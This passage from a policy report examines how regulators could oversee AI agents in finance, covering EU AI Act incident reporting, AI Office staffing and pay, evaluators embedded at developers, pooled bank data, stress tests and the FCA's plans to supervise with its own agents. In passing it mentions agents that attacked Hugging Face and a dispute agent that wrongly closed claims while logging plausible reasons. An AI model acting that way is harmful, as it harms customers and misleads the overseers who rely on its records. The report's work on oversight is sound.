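Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the duty depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, which is hard to establish when a model, several tools and the user firm's settings all contributed. Suppose a bank in Dublin uses an agent to assess loans, and the agent refuses many applicants from one country because the identity-check service is slow to read their passports. The bank sees the refusals, the integrator's logs show failed identity checks, and the identity company's records show slow responses. The developer may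 see nothing unusual. The refusals might be unlawful discrimination, but somebody would have to combine the three sets of records to find the pattern.

The Act's wording is less strict than this suggests. A reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough for a report, and the provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The provider therefore doesn't need a full diagnosis, but it does need some reason to suspect its own product. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the provider must investigate the incident but has no specific duty to report what it finds. Developers that follow the Code of Practice for advanced models must report in more detail.

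Regulators have other sources of information. Customers can complain, whistleblowers have legal protection, and integrators can report a developer they suspect of breaking the rules. Authorities can also demand documents and data, inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, examine source code.

Using these powers on an agent may require two authorities. If one company makes both the model and the system, the EU's AI Office generally supervises both. If the integrator built its product on another company's model, a national authority supervises the product and the AI Office supervises the model. The Dublin bank's problem arose from how the model, the product and a tool interacted, so neither authority would oversee all of it. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information firms already report under the Act, which would at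 least let someone compare the records.

### Staff, pay and computers

The Act gives individuals no right to sue under it, so enforcement falls almost entirely on these authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140. That was about nine months before its main enforcement powers over developers began. The 125 included lawyers, economists and administrators in six units, some of which promote AI rather than police it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone, and 200 working on the Act as a whole. Germany's draft law proposed 100 staff for its national body.

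METR, a non-profit evaluator, had 30 staff working almost entirely on the risks of agents built from the most advanced models. Gardhouse and colleagues infer from this that the AI Office can't cover the full range of agents with the staff it has. The comparison is rough because a regulator can order a developer to produce test results instead of running every test itself, though it still needs people who can recognise a bad test.

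Pay makes such people hard to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues compare annual base pay for senior technical jobs, converted to dollars.

| Employer | Base pay | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 | Official EU salary grades |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 | Published pay bands |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 | Salaries offered for technical roles |
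| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000 | Salaries reported on recruitment websites |

The table somewhat overstates the AI Office's disadvantage, because EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries and many receive allowances, but it also leaves out the shares that AI companies give their staff. The gap between the AI Office and the UK institute matters most, since both are public bodies and the EU could close it without matching what the companies pay. The institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office would get the computing power to test advanced models.

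However, the UK institute is not a regulator, so it can study a model that a developer lets it test but can't fine the developer or order a recall. British regulators have those kinds of powers over the firms they supervise, but they have to get much of their expertise on advanced models from elsewhere. Mills therefore recommends that the FCA build closer ties with the institute.

### Evaluators inside the developers

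In late 2026 two developers let outside evaluators work within their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

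An evaluator with this access might have heard about the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May, weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders normally see only what a company chooses to release.

Regulators gain less. They can read the published reports, and a finding could give them grounds to open an investigation, but neither announcement gives them a right to the evaluators' unpublished evidence. Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, whom American regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change. METR can publish a warning, but it can't order a developer to act on it. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft in Congress, would come closer to bank examination by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

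The arrangements also draw on the same few specialists regulators want to hire. Six people would be a fifth of the staff that Gardhouse and colleagues counted at METR. The arrangements would not cover the bank's dispute product, because its maker is an integrator with no evaluators in its offices.

### Failures that no single firm can see

Some failures are too small to notice at any one firm. Suppose 20 banks run dispute agents on the same model, and each agent decides 1,000 claims a week and normally rejects 30% of them. An update raises the rate to 32%. Each bank now rejects about 20 more claims a week, which is hard to distinguish from chance because the weekly number commonly varies by about 15. Across all 20 banks, though, the agents reject about 400 more claims a week, while chance would usually move the total by only about 65. A regulator with figures from every bank could see the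 change within a week. Mills warns more generally that firms may each observe signals too weak to prompt action.

A wave of false claims could produce the same rise in the pooled figures, so to find the cause, the regulator would have to compare banks that use the updated model with banks that don't. To do that, it would need to know which model each bank's agent runs on, which some banks may not know.

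Agents can also act alike even when none is faulty. Reed and colleagues argue that agents built on similar models and trained on overlapping data may settle on the same strategy, producing stronger and faster herding than before. People can also act in concert without intending to, although Reed and colleagues say they do so only on purpose. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, each trying to get their money out before the others, but many first had to hear the news and decide to act. Mills imagines a savings market in which agents continually move customers' money to better rates. If one model advised millions of customers, a small cut in a bank's interest rate could trigger a very large outflow before the bank's managers met to discuss it. Mills calls this a theoretical possibility, and it depends on far more people delegating their finances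 than do so today.

Dependence on a few suppliers is a more familiar danger. Firms told Mills that they rely on a core group of American models and a handful of large cloud companies, so one failure could disrupt many of them at once. In October 2025, for example, a fault at Amazon Web Services in Virginia interrupted online banking at Lloyds and Halifax, along with the British tax authority's website. A bank can keep a second supplier in reserve, but this helps little if both suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company. An agent tested on one model may also behave differently on another. The critical third parties regime could bring such suppliers under financial regulators' supervision.

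### Stress tests for AI

The Bank of England already tests lenders by asking how much money they would lose in an imaginary recession. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, called for similar tests designed for AI. Reed and colleagues report that the committee wanted the tests by the end of the year. Such recommendations don't bind the regulators. In July, Mills was still saying that supervision "will need" to stress-test how firms' systems behave together, and proposed rehearsing the response to an AI incident that affected several firms.

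The easiest test would be for each bank to switch off its agent for a day and see whether its staff can still decide claims. This might expose, for example, that a bank has kept only four people from a team of 50.

An unannounced change in a shared model is harder to simulate, because the developer would have to supply an altered version and the banks would have to run it on realistic claims. Testing how agents react to one another is harder still. Reed and colleagues note that the tools for protecting the financial system were designed for human failures, not interactions between software agents. No bank can test those interactions alone, so a regulator would have to connect copies of many firms' agents in one simulated market. The results would depend heavily on that market's design, as they do in the price-fixing experiments.

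### Supervising with AI

Mills recommends that the FCA use its own agents, in what the review calls an agentic supervisory model. At first they would search and summarise documents for supervisors. Later they would sort firms' submissions, compare the evidence with the FCA's expectations, link evidence from different firms, and draft requests for information. A firm's agent might eventually answer the FCA's agent directly. Other tools would monitor complaints, prices and customer outcomes across the market in near real time.

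The FCA's agents could prepare an action for a supervisor to approve, but Mills would not let them act while people merely observed. Staff would still decide whether to intervene or take enforcement action.

The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, first responded by thanking Mills and saying that the recommendations built on work the FCA was already doing, but he did not accept or reject any of them individually. The regulator was more definite in October 2026, when it said it planned to become an "agentic regulator", using AI to automate more supervision, analyse firms' activities and intervene sooner, as Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports.

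Firms would bear part of the cost, because they fund the FCA through fees and would have to supply timely data in a standard form. Mills expects large firms to manage this first and would give small ones simpler systems or more time. Staff time could limit the FCA more than money. If its software checked 100 measures at each of 1,000 firms every week, and each check had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, supervisors would have about 100 false alarms to examine a week. They would also be approving work that an agent had prepared, and clerks and programmers tend to miss mistakes when they do this.

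Regulators may also struggle to get the data they need. Reed and colleagues say that reviewers need logs, test results and system documents while the agent is running, and perhaps the authority to suspend it. The FCA can demand information from the bank, but the integrator or developer may hold the most useful logs. Even with more logs, reviewers might have missed the bad weekend, because the agent could have recorded a plausible reason for each closure. The share of decisions that staff or the Financial Ombudsman Service later reversed would be a better signal. Reversals arrive late, but unlike the agent's own log, they indicate that a decision was wrong.

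The FCA might also buy its agents from the same developers as the firms it supervises. If its agent and a bank's ran on the same model, the FCA's agent might accept the bank's reasons for closing claims too readily, much as the chief executive in Anthropic's shop shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. An outage could also stop both agents at once. The FCA could reduce this risk by using a different model from most banks, relying on ordinary statistics to raise the first alarm, and having staff read a random sample of files. Mills would hold the FCA's AI to the standards it sets for firms, including that people can explain and audit its work.

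Reed and colleagues suspect that only the major AI companies have enough expertise to analyse these risks, and suggest that regulation might require them to do so. A developer could see patterns across its customers that a single bank would miss. But it would be looking for faults in its own product, so a regulator would need an independent way to check its findings.

### Evidence that reaches several regulators

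A bias check that the FCA requires can also give other regulators evidence against the bank. If the check finds bias, the written results prove that the bank knew about it, so those regulators don't have to argue that it should have known.

The laws may also conflict. Reed and colleagues list the regimes that apply to an EU bank when it scores borrowers, including the GDPR, the AI Act, consumer credit rules and equality law, and argue that these assess the same system in incompatible ways. For example, a financial regulator may want the bank to keep logs of every step its agent took, while data protection law requires the bank to delete personal data it no longer needs. The bank can usually satisfy both by setting a retention period and recording the reason for it, but this would be easier if the regulators agreed on the period first.

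Firms asked the DRCF for that kind of consistency. Mills thinks coordination matters more in Britain because the country has no dedicated AI regulator or general AI law. Mills wants the authorities to agree in advance who would lead the response to an AI incident and when to escalate it. A shared plan would save the bank from having to explain the weekend's events four times, though it could still face four penalties.

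Aviation offers one way to keep that risk from discouraging reports. American pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. A similar scheme for AI agents could protect a bank from penalties if it caught ten wrongful account closures on Saturday, stopped the agent and told an independent body what had happened. The bank would still have to compensate the ten customers. Other banks could learn from the report and check their own agents before the next weekend.
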